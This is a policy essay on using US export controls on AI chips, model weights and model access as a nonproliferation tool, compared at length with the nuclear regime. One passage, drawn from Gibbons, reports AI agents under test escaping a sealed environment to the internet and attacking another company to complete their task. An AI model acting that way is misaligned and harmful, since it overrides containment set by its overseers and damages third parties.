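# Export controls as a nonproliferation tool for frontier AI

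## Nonproliferation regimes, export controls and the inputs of frontier AI

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and for what purpose. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the ability to train and run them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, took the first large step. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it announced limits on China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military applications.

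Some analysts and officials expect export controls on AI to do more than hold back one country's armed forces. They think the controls can work like a nonproliferation regime, the set of treaties, supplier rules, inspections and incentives that limits who acquires a dangerous technology. They usually have the nuclear regime in mind. Export controls are only one part of that regime, and AI has no comparable treaty or inspectorate.

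### The nuclear regime

The legal foundation is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which dates from 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and a later test cannot change that status. India, which exploded a device in 1974, could therefore join only by giving up its weapons.

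Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive or make them. Article III requires these non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting that check whether technology supplied for permitted uses is used only for those purposes. It also bars every party from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce the kinds that can fuel a bomb, unless safeguards cover the material. A non-nuclear-weapon state that wants to import a reactor must therefore accept inspections.

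The states without nuclear weapons received commitments in return. Article IV affirms their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, though it sets no deadline. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Because the treaty is a bargain as well as a prohibition, anyone who uses it as a model for AI has to specify what states would get in return for accepting limits.

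The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration on site and rely on seals and surveillance equipment between visits. Because a declaration can be incomplete, many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which, according to the IAEA, gives inspectors broader rights of access to information and sites so that they can also look for undeclared activity.

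For 2024, the IAEA reported safeguards in 190 states and more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. Of those states, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of these also had the Additional Protocol. Yet the agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states, about two in five of those under safeguards. In most of the others, it could conclude this only for declared material. In 2026, the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, again gave the number of states with the broader conclusion as 75. Coverage remains this limited even though inspectors have half a century of practice and can weigh and measure nuclear material.

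The treaty does not require safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states, as the Arms Control Association points out, although all five have volunteered selected civilian facilities for inspection.

The last part is a group of supplier states (states whose firms make a controlled item, or a part or tool that cannot easily be replaced). Article III names no items, so these states had to agree on what it covered. India's test in 1974 made this urgent by showing that a state could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group recounts this history in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the IAEA circulated. The group published guidelines in 1978 with a "trigger list" of specifically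 nuclear items, so called because the sale of any of them triggers a demand for safeguards in the buyer's country.

Iraq, a party to the treaty, exposed a gap in the trigger list by buying ordinary industrial equipment that no list covered and using it to build items that were on the list. In 1992 the group added a second list, of dual-use items, which have both nuclear and non-nuclear applications. In the same year it began requiring non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just on the goods they imported, as a condition of supply. In 2004 it added a "catch-all" provision, under which governments should require permission even for unlisted items if these may be meant for a nuclear explosive programme.

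The Nuclear Suppliers Group is influential but has little formal power. Its 48 participating governments include Russia and China. It describes itself as a voluntary association that decides by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Each government writes the guidelines into its own legislation and rules on its own exports. The arrangement depends mostly on sharing information. When one government refuses to allow the sale of a dual-use item, it notifies the others, and they do not approve the same sale without consulting it first. Refusals are rare, and almost all have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

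### How an export control works

The US system is based on the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS runs. Its terms are easiest to follow through an example, such as a US firm that wants to sell servers full of AI chips (data-centre processors built for training or running large AI models) to a company in Malaysia.

The firm first looks for its product on the control list, which gives each sensitive item a code and a technical description. The most powerful AI chips come under the code 3A090. The code and the destination together determine whether the firm needs a licence, which is government permission for a particular export and names the item, the recipient and often the use. Exports of these chips to Malaysia now generally need one. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS extended the licence requirement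 to Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026, with an exclusion for buyers that have US headquarters, because of the risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of a lawfully exported item to a recipient or use that the licence does not allow.

Exports of goods that could otherwise be traded freely can still be restricted because of their end user, the person or organisation that will finally receive them, or their end use. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations to which exports need a licence. End-use rules can allow a chip to go to a hospital but not to a weapons laboratory, and they apply to an exporter that knows of a forbidden use even if neither the item nor the buyer is on a list.

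If the firm does need a licence, the outcome depends heavily on how officials review the application. They refuse by default under a "presumption of denial", but weigh each application on its merits under "case-by-case review". The difference can matter as much as the list of controlled items. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), BIS kept the licence requirement for sales to China of the H200, a chip designed by the US firm Nvidia, but moved applications from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

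US export controls still apply after the first delivery. If the Malaysian company ships the servers to a third country (a re-export) or sells them to another buyer in Malaysia (an in-country transfer), it may need US permission, even though no American takes part. BIS has worried since early on about goods reaching forbidden buyers through third countries. In October 2023 it extended licence requirements to 43 countries in response to China's use of transshipment points, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. US law also covers certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology or software. Otherwise the controls would miss many advanced AI chips, since most are made in Taiwan.

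When a firm releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations also treat this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". For example, a chip designer in California who shows a controlled design file to a Chinese colleague there has exported it to China under these rules.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed letter" instead of issuing a general rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. The letter covered access to two models by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the case as the first known US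 use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Export controls on the inputs of frontier AI correspond to the supplier controls in the nuclear regime and to little else in it. One government writes the list, grants the licences and punishes violations. A licence can impose conditions on a foreign buyer, but no international inspectorate checks compliance, and the buyer's government has made no treaty commitment.

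### What goes into a frontier model and what comes out

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. It starts from roughly random numbers, runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. This process repeats over enormous quantities of text, code and images. Further rounds of training reward the model for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, or for tasks it completes.

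Frontier AI takes chips, data, algorithms and people. Chips supply compute, the computing power used to train or run models, which can be measured in arithmetic operations or in numbers of chips. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains that BIS targeted large clusters of chips because the most advanced models need them. Running a trained model also takes chips, so a country short of them may have a good model and still be unable to offer it to many users.

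Data comes from the public internet, from publishers and other owners who sell it, and increasingly from other models. Algorithms are the designs and training methods. Researchers publish some of these, and companies keep others secret. People matter because much of what makes a training run succeed is unwritten know-how.

Frontier AI development has two outputs, the model's weights and access to the model. The weights fit in a file, and whoever holds it can run the model without the developer's knowledge and can also alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. A model is called open-weight if its developer publishes this file for anyone to download. When a developer provides access, it keeps the file and customers send questions or tasks over a network, through an app or through an interface that other companies build into their own products. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce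 Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of the leading US models remain in the United States while customers around the world use the models' capabilities. A developer can monitor, limit and cut off access, but it cannot recall a weights file that someone has copied.

### Chips, weights and access

For frontier AI, a government can realistically put export controls only on chips, weights and access. Data is too widely available to control. US regulations exclude published information and fundamental research, and therefore a large share of the algorithms. Licensing can do little to control what engineers already know.

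Chips are the most tangible of the three inputs. Few companies can make the best ones, and customs officers can count them, which is roughly why people compare them with uranium. But a customer can also rent chips in another country's data centre and use them remotely. BIS (2026) said that its latest rule brings controls on such remote access closer to those on physical shipment.

Export controls on model weights have a much shorter history. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, along with AI chips, to any destination. BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most companies would have had to comply. The control-list entry for weights remained in the regulations until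 BIS removed it in November 2026.

It is unsettled whether access to a model counts as an export. The Commerce Department assumed that it does in its letter to Anthropic, a position that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls novel. No court reviewed that position in the weeks the order lasted. The department exempted some "trusted partners" on 26 June and then lifted the controls, as Zafar (2026) reported on 1 July in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. At the end of 2026, only chips are under a detailed standing rule.

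Morrison Foerster describe the growth of the US controls as having come "in fits and starts". The main steps are these:

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts China's access to high-end chips and to the means of making them.
- 17 October 2023: BIS extends the controls to less capable chips and to more countries.
- 15 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing for AI chips and a control on model weights.
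- 13 May 2025: BIS announces the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 15 January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department requires licences for two Anthropic models, and drops the requirement within three weeks.
- 19 November 2026: A BIS rule on remote access takes effect and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

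## The argument that AI chips can be controlled like enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent. Reaching that level takes a large plant with thousands of centrifuges. The physics of a simple bomb has been public for decades, so a would-be builder mostly lacks the material. Nonproliferation policy therefore concentrates on enriched uranium, plutonium (the other bomb material) and the machines that produce them.

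*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares the production of AI models to that of nuclear material. Mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment turns that into reactor fuel or bomb material. Factories turn raw materials into AI chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. Each process has an input that is slow and expensive to produce, and a government that controls this input may not need to control everything else.

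Other nuclear comparisons are looser. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested one of the US agency that regulates nuclear power plants. Those are ideas about institutions. The argument about chips concerns a physical input and is easier to test. It needs five conditions to hold:

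1. Frontier capability depends on the controlled input.
2. The few supplier states act together.
3. Suppliers can identify the recipients and check on them after the sale.
4. The capability does not spread quickly by other routes.
5. The time gained is worth its cost.

### Why frontier models depend on a few firms' chips

The case is strongest on the link between chips and capability. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in the thirteen years to 2023. Better hardware explains little of this growth. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, which would multiply it by 40 to 90 over thirteen years. Most of the remaining growth, a factor of several million, came from developers spending more on chips.

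AI developers spent heavily on compute because the returns were reliable. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, with each tenfold increase in compute cutting the error by roughly the same proportion. These laws are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which can appear suddenly. A government that counts chips can therefore estimate who can train a frontier model, but it will know much less about what the model can do.

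Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explicitly assumes that scaling will continue. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2, and Belfield expects another jump of that size to be possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much power as a city of a million people uses. Belfield also names developments that would undermine the argument: scaling laws could stop holding, electricity could prove hard to concentrate in one place, algorithms could become much better, or training could be spread over many distant sites.

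Proponents also argue that the United States has its largest lead in chips. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in Foreign Affairs that US firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 per cent.

Nuclear analysts use "breakout time" to mean the minimum time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A rough counterpart for AI is the time a country's chips would need to complete a training run, which is the number of operations the run requires divided by the number the chips can perform per second. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If a country had 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second (about 40 per cent of its rated speed), together they would perform 8 × 10¹⁸ per second and could train GPT-4 in about 29 days. The run that Belfield thinks possible by 2030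 needs 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which would take the same chips almost 800 years.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is fixed, while the compute needed for a frontier AI model keeps growing. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb. A stock of chips that would have put a country among the leaders in AI in 2023 is now far too small. If the compute of leading models doubles every six months, a stock that is just sufficient today will provide a quarter of what is needed in a year and a sixteenth in two. Stockpiling is therefore a poor defence against chip controls, whereas highly enriched uranium stays usable almost indefinitely. For the same reason, chip controls can work despite some leakage. A few hundred smuggled chips will not train a frontier model, but 25 kilograms of smuggled highly enriched uranium could become a weapon.

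By contrast, the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls as algorithms improve. The same 20,000 chips can train a model of GPT-4's quality in less time each year. Chip controls are therefore better at keeping a country away from the frontier than at keeping it below a fixed level of danger.

Frontier chips come from very few companies. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the usual type of AI chip, at over 90 per cent. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips made with the most advanced processes, and South Korea's Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars.

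Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield is also a lead author of the paper by Sastry and colleagues, which gives the same range for the nuclear items and credits it to a 2019 study, so the two works amount to one piece of evidence. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how concentrated chips are relative to the nuclear trade, because dual-use equipment is the part of that trade with the most makers. Only a handful of companies sell enriched uranium. Chips look about as concentrated as that, which still helps considerably in controlling them.

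Another advantage is that state-of-the-art AI chips are a tiny share of all chips manufactured, most of which go into products such as phones, cars and household appliances. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing and non-AI chips from any controls, and a government can do so without weakening the controls much.

This concentration means that few governments have to agree on controls, chiefly those of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, but it doesn't guarantee that they want the same thing or will act together. Washington and Moscow could cooperate as nuclear suppliers because both already had the bomb and neither wanted others to get it. China is the main target of the chip controls and also the state with the most reason to become a supplier. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that US export controls encourage the creation of a chip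 supply chain without US inputs. The concentration of supply is therefore partly self-undermining, because the more the suppliers use it to restrict exports, the more reason others have to build their own supply chain.

### Checks after the sale, copied models and the value of delay

A supplier also has to know where its chips are, and Sastry and colleagues give three reasons to think it can. First, AI training needs large buildings that use a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class used to train GPT-4. Second, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same computing power at once. Third, chips can be counted, and their speed and memory can be measured. The paper outlines ways to use these properties, such as an international chip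 registry.

These properties belong mostly to the finished cluster. A satellite can find a data centre, but most large data centres house ordinary servers, and an image of the roof will not show what is running inside. An operator could also put the building underground or within another industrial site, at extra cost. Before installation, a chip is a small object in a crate. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes chip smuggling as reportedly widespread and cites allegations that Malaysia and Singapore have served as grey markets for China. The check is therefore weakest between the factory and the data centre, which is where smugglers would divert chips.

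AI capability can also spread without any chips changing hands, a limit of the analogy that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Knowing how to design a bomb has rarely been enough for a state to build one, because the fissile material remained out of reach. But anyone who obtains a model's weights can skip training, which takes tens of thousands of chips, and run a copy on perhaps a few dozen. Unlike enriched uranium, the weights can also be duplicated at no cost.

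Model weights can spread if a developer publishes them or someone steals them. Belfield reports that in 2024 no company met the third of five security levels defined by the US research organisation RAND. A developer at that level could probably stop criminal hackers or a disloyal employee, but stopping the intelligence service of a capable state would take level four or five. Sastry and colleagues conclude that chip controls need to be combined with strong cybersecurity, and that governments should act before powerful weights are widely available. They do not claim that chip controls can contain a model once its weights have been published or stolen.

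Even with perfect security, each capability would eventually spread as training became cheaper. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may influence "not whether but *when*" a capability becomes available, and to whom. If so, controls only postpone the harm unless governments use the delay. Sastry and colleagues want governments to use it to prepare for wide diffusion, for instance by building defences with the strongest models before others have comparable ones.

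The value of delay also depends on how fast AI is moving. In December 2025 President Trump approved export licences for certain advanced chips, and former Biden administration officials objected. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that their concern makes most sense if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) is close. A short lead at the decisive moment could then be worth almost any loss of sales. If superintelligence is distant, strict controls may fail anyway while shutting US suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

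AI models have advanced quickly since February 2026, when Brookings wrongly thought progress had reached a plateau. Its argument that the value of delay depends on the pace of progress still holds, but it now favours export controls, because a year's delay is worth more when the frontier moves faster. Faster progress also makes a badly drawn rule more harmful. Chatham House complains that inconsistent US policy has left companies in the supply chain unable to plan.

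### Rivals, terrorists and bargaining power

Nonproliferation has at least three purposes, though advocates of chip controls often speak of it as if it had one. The five conditions bear on each purpose differently.

One purpose of export controls is to keep a rival great power behind in AI. Chips suit this purpose because the number needed for frontier AI keeps growing, so a rival that obtains some of them can still fall behind. But a great power has the money, engineers and time to build its own chip industry, and it can retaliate.

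Export controls are also meant to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, criminal groups and rogue states. Even without export controls, terrorists could not assemble tens of thousands of AI chips, and could not train a frontier model if they had them. They are more likely to download a released model, steal one or misuse a commercial service, so controls on weights and access matter most for this purpose. Chip controls help indirectly, by limiting how many organisations can train a dangerous model that might then leak. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and chip controls would not stop anyone from training those.

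In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy of deterrence for rivals and nonproliferation for rogue actors. They named the deterrence scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to win dominance through superintelligence would have to expect other states to sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents the strategy to general readers and calls for stronger cyberattack capabilities and closer surveillance of rivals' AI programmes. For nonproliferation, it proposes treating AI chips "more like uranium", with tighter export controls and monitoring to keep computing power from "dangerous people".

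"Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, prescribes deterrence for rival great powers and nonproliferation for terrorists. US policy has not followed that division. BIS wrote its 2022 rules for China, a nuclear-armed great power, so most US controls apply a nonproliferation tool to a country for which the paper prescribes deterrence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers little guidance here because it accepted the arsenals of the existing nuclear powers.

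Suppliers can also use access to chips as an incentive. Belfield proposes an arrangement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only states that regulate frontier AI to an agreed international standard could import the best chips. Of the three purposes, this one is closest to the treaty's bargain and has the most demanding requirements. The supplier must be willing to sell to a state that complies and able to refuse one that does not, and the buyer must believe both.

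In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Winter-Levy (2024) similarly divides US opinion into three competing strategies. One would control AI exports and another would promote them. The third, which the paper calls a strategy of leverage, falls between the two and would use AI exports to extract geopolitical and technological concessions. Its supporters are promoters of international safety and security standards and more traditional foreign-policy practitioners who want influence in swing states. Winter-Levy calls the three groupings "crude" and "stylized", and notes that a person may favour controls on chips but oppose them on software.

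The list is useful because it includes an aim that the nuclear analogy tends to hide, which is to win influence by selling the technology abroad. Few governments thought that selling enrichment plants worldwide would do this, but many US officials think that selling US chips worldwide will, because a country that builds its data centres around Nvidia's products is less likely to buy Huawei's.

Officials can combine these aims up to a point. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes that rule as an attempt to balance all three: control over the technology, promotion of US products and leverage for deals with individual countries. The balance is hard to maintain because a permanent ban leaves nothing to bargain with, and a government that sells chips whenever it is offered a good enough deal cannot also claim that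 they are too dangerous to sell. Chatham House finds this fault in both the Biden and Trump administrations, saying that each treated advanced chips as a prize to restrict or trade and had not thought hard enough about where AI is heading.

### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an AI chip corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to enriched uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Nuclear safeguards rely largely on accounting for material. If less uranium leaves a plant than entered it, inspectors know that some is missing. A data centre processes data rather than material, so inspectors have no such balance to check. The same chips can model protein folding and then help design a weapon without any change in the amount of material on site.

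Uranium's enrichment level also indicates its likely use. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent is fuel for power reactors, while uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few uses other than bombs and certain special reactors. A chip's specification shows how fast it is but almost nothing about what its owner intends to do with it. Port authorities can detect nuclear material by its radiation, and inspectors can use its emissions to determine its exact composition, but neither method works on chips, which don't emit radiation. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a regime for chips could not use these techniques and would have to rely on serial numbers, inspections and intelligence.

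In 2026 critics raised a broader objection, about who makes AI and why. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), published in War on the Rocks, starts from the US military's term "surety", which means that nuclear weapons are safe, secure and "under positive control". States keep their weapons in military custody and build systems to prevent unauthorised use. AI companies' business model, Gibbons writes, relies on rapid and wide distribution. Their limits on access have been modest exceptions, such as Anthropic's initial release of Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted users so that they could repair security flaws.

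Gibbons gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in a sealed environment. The agents found a way out to the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task. Gibbons concludes that surety looks much easier for nuclear weapons than for advanced models.

Gibbons criticizes treating models like warheads and does not discuss chip controls. A supporter of chip controls could accept the whole criticism and reply that it strengthens their case, because if companies cannot keep a finished model under positive control, governments should act on the inputs. But this reply works only until someone has trained the model, since chip controls restrict the inputs to training and not the finished model.

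In September 2026, two experts published a wider critique in Foreign Affairs, and the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried it in Russian. The experts argue that nuclear material is far easier to track than the components of AI, that states built and still hold nuclear weapons while private companies lead in AI, and that nuclear technology has fairly narrow uses while AI is entering almost every industry. Digi24's Romanian account of the essay, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, adds that models can be copied, transferred and adapted. Gibbons quotes the essay's claim that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a capable model.

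The public learned what nuclear weapons do in August 1945. AI has had no such event, and the two experts doubt that incidents like the escapes from test environments, which most people never notice, will sustain support for strict oversight. They also consider the nuclear record weaker than its admirers suppose, because pressure from the superpowers and the expense of a weapons programme often did more than institutions to limit proliferation, and several determined states got the bomb anyway. This last point is less damaging to chip controls than it seems, since some states gave up because a bomb cost too much, and chip controls are meant to raise the cost of frontier AI.

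An older objection concerns thresholds. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers in June 2025, argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or lacks one, while the strategic value of AI is continuous. Even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas having a somewhat weaker model leaves a country only somewhat worse off. If this is right, AI has no natural counterpart to the treaty's line between states with the bomb and states without, and any threshold in an export rule is a judgement that somebody will have to keep revising. The article goes further and rejects the nuclear analogy as a basis for AI policy, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology.

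The objection is stronger against a treaty modelled on the nuclear one than against the controls themselves. A single failure defeats a control on a binary technology, but AI is a continuous one, so halving a rival's supply of chips still achieves something even if the rival has models. Whether that gain justifies the lost trade depends on the size of each, which an analogy cannot show.

Defenders of the comparison reply mainly that the nuclear regime looked just as unlikely at the start. In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, a historian of the IAEA recalls that several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought it impossible to stop nuclear weapons from spreading worldwide, and that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after 1945. But the historian also notes that states which write rules for a technology are claiming leadership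 in it. Other governments will probably see US proposals on chips as such a claim.

Sastry and colleagues accept that the nuclear rules grew out of crises and became a patchwork. They still regard them as a proof of concept because the rules have governed a sought-after technology with civilian and military uses at global scale, and there has been no act of nuclear terrorism in almost eighty years. That absence is some evidence that the rules work, but it cannot show how much they contributed, because a bomb is also very hard for a small group to build.

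Some of the disagreement is about whether domestic or international controls should come first. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an October 2026 podcast episode, LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Belfield's plan also starts at home, with companies assessing the risks of large training runs and notifying their government before they begin. An inspectorate and an agreement on chips come later. The United States went in the opposite order, restricting other countries' access to chips in 2022, a year before it first required its own developers to report on large clusters.

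## What nuclear and Cold War export controls achieved

Export controls can prevent a target from acquiring a technology, delay the acquisition, or make the target pay more or settle for a worse version. None of these effects can be observed directly, because each depends on what would have happened without the control. There is fairly good historical evidence that controls delayed targets and left them with more expensive or worse technology. The evidence for prevention comes mainly from cases where suppliers backed their controls with political pressure.

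### What nuclear trade contributed to the bomb

Only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa later gave them up. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) counts seven new nuclear states between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014.

Gheorghe attributes the slowdown to the market for nuclear technology. When many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against each other and obtain better equipment with fewer conditions. The great powers can stop this by limiting what suppliers sell and insisting on safeguards, but only if their rivalry is mild enough for them to cooperate, as it was from the mid-1970s. The timing of the slowdown fits this explanation, but ten countries in seventy years is a small sample, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also took effect in that period.

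*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of states from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. For example, India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use, and Iran carried out secret plutonium experiments between 1988 and 1992 with fuel pellets irradiated in a reactor supplied by the United States (Fuhrmann, *Iran's Nuclear Program*).

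If supplying nuclear technology speeds proliferation, withholding it should slow proliferation. But Fuhrmann's statistics may partly reflect what governments already intended, because a government that is already considering a bomb has an extra reason to sign cooperation agreements.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) also found a weaker link between nuclear power and weapons than most analysts assume. States that were generating nuclear power, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely than other states to seek weapons, and those that did seek them were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller argues that a power programme builds skills but also gives foreign intelligence agencies more to watch, through its foreign contracts, and leaves the state vulnerable to sanctions that can cripple its reactors.

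Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements and Miller studied power programmes, so they can both be right. A supply relationship makes the buyer more capable and gives the supplier leverage over it. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Miller warns that the United States is losing that leverage as its nuclear industry shrinks. Officials who want the world's data centres to run on US chips make much the same argument.

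### Centrifuges and the limits of denial

The case against nuclear supply controls rests largely on the gas centrifuge. It spins uranium in gaseous form so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 gathers at the wall, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Many centrifuges in sequence repeat this step until the uranium is enriched enough.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp as writing that early US enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

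In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concluded that technology stopped being a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, and that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Kemp examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, using formerly secret US and British studies, and Kemp's team interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. As Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports, Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources, which many or most developing countries could now match. Australia's project had three to six researchers in its first three years.

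US officials had foreseen this. Half a century earlier, the contractor Union Carbide had judged in a report, since declassified and published by the National Security Archive (2012), that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build. Secrecy also came too late, because Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge, described the design in an unclassified report at the University of Virginia in 1960. The director of Iraq's centrifuge programme later claimed to have got a copy from an Italian on the original distribution list.

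Kemp's history is strong evidence that denying technology does not by itself prevent proliferation, although it covers enrichment rather than finished weapons. Italy and Sweden mastered the centrifuge but never built a bomb. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp attributes such restraint to these states' economic and security ties and to norms against nuclear weapons. If that is right, supply controls contributed little to that restraint, and Kemp therefore wants policy to focus on why states seek the bomb.

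### Delay, added cost and the Khan network

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that all seven countries that began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 got the bomb, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. Supplier controls tightened over the same period, but Hymans mainly blames the later projects' poorer record on governments that managed their scientists badly.

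Kemp found the same weakness in Libya and possibly Iraq, and added that technology barriers can make it worse. Controls may therefore greatly hinder a badly run programme but have little effect on a well-run one.

Specialists in export controls make similarly modest claims. Brockmann (2019), writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says that well-designed controls can expose and frustrate weapons efforts or make them more expensive and diplomatically damaging. India's experience after 1974 fits this. Canada cut off its help, so India had to finish the second reactor at its Rajasthan plant largely by itself. The reactor entered service in 1981, and India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

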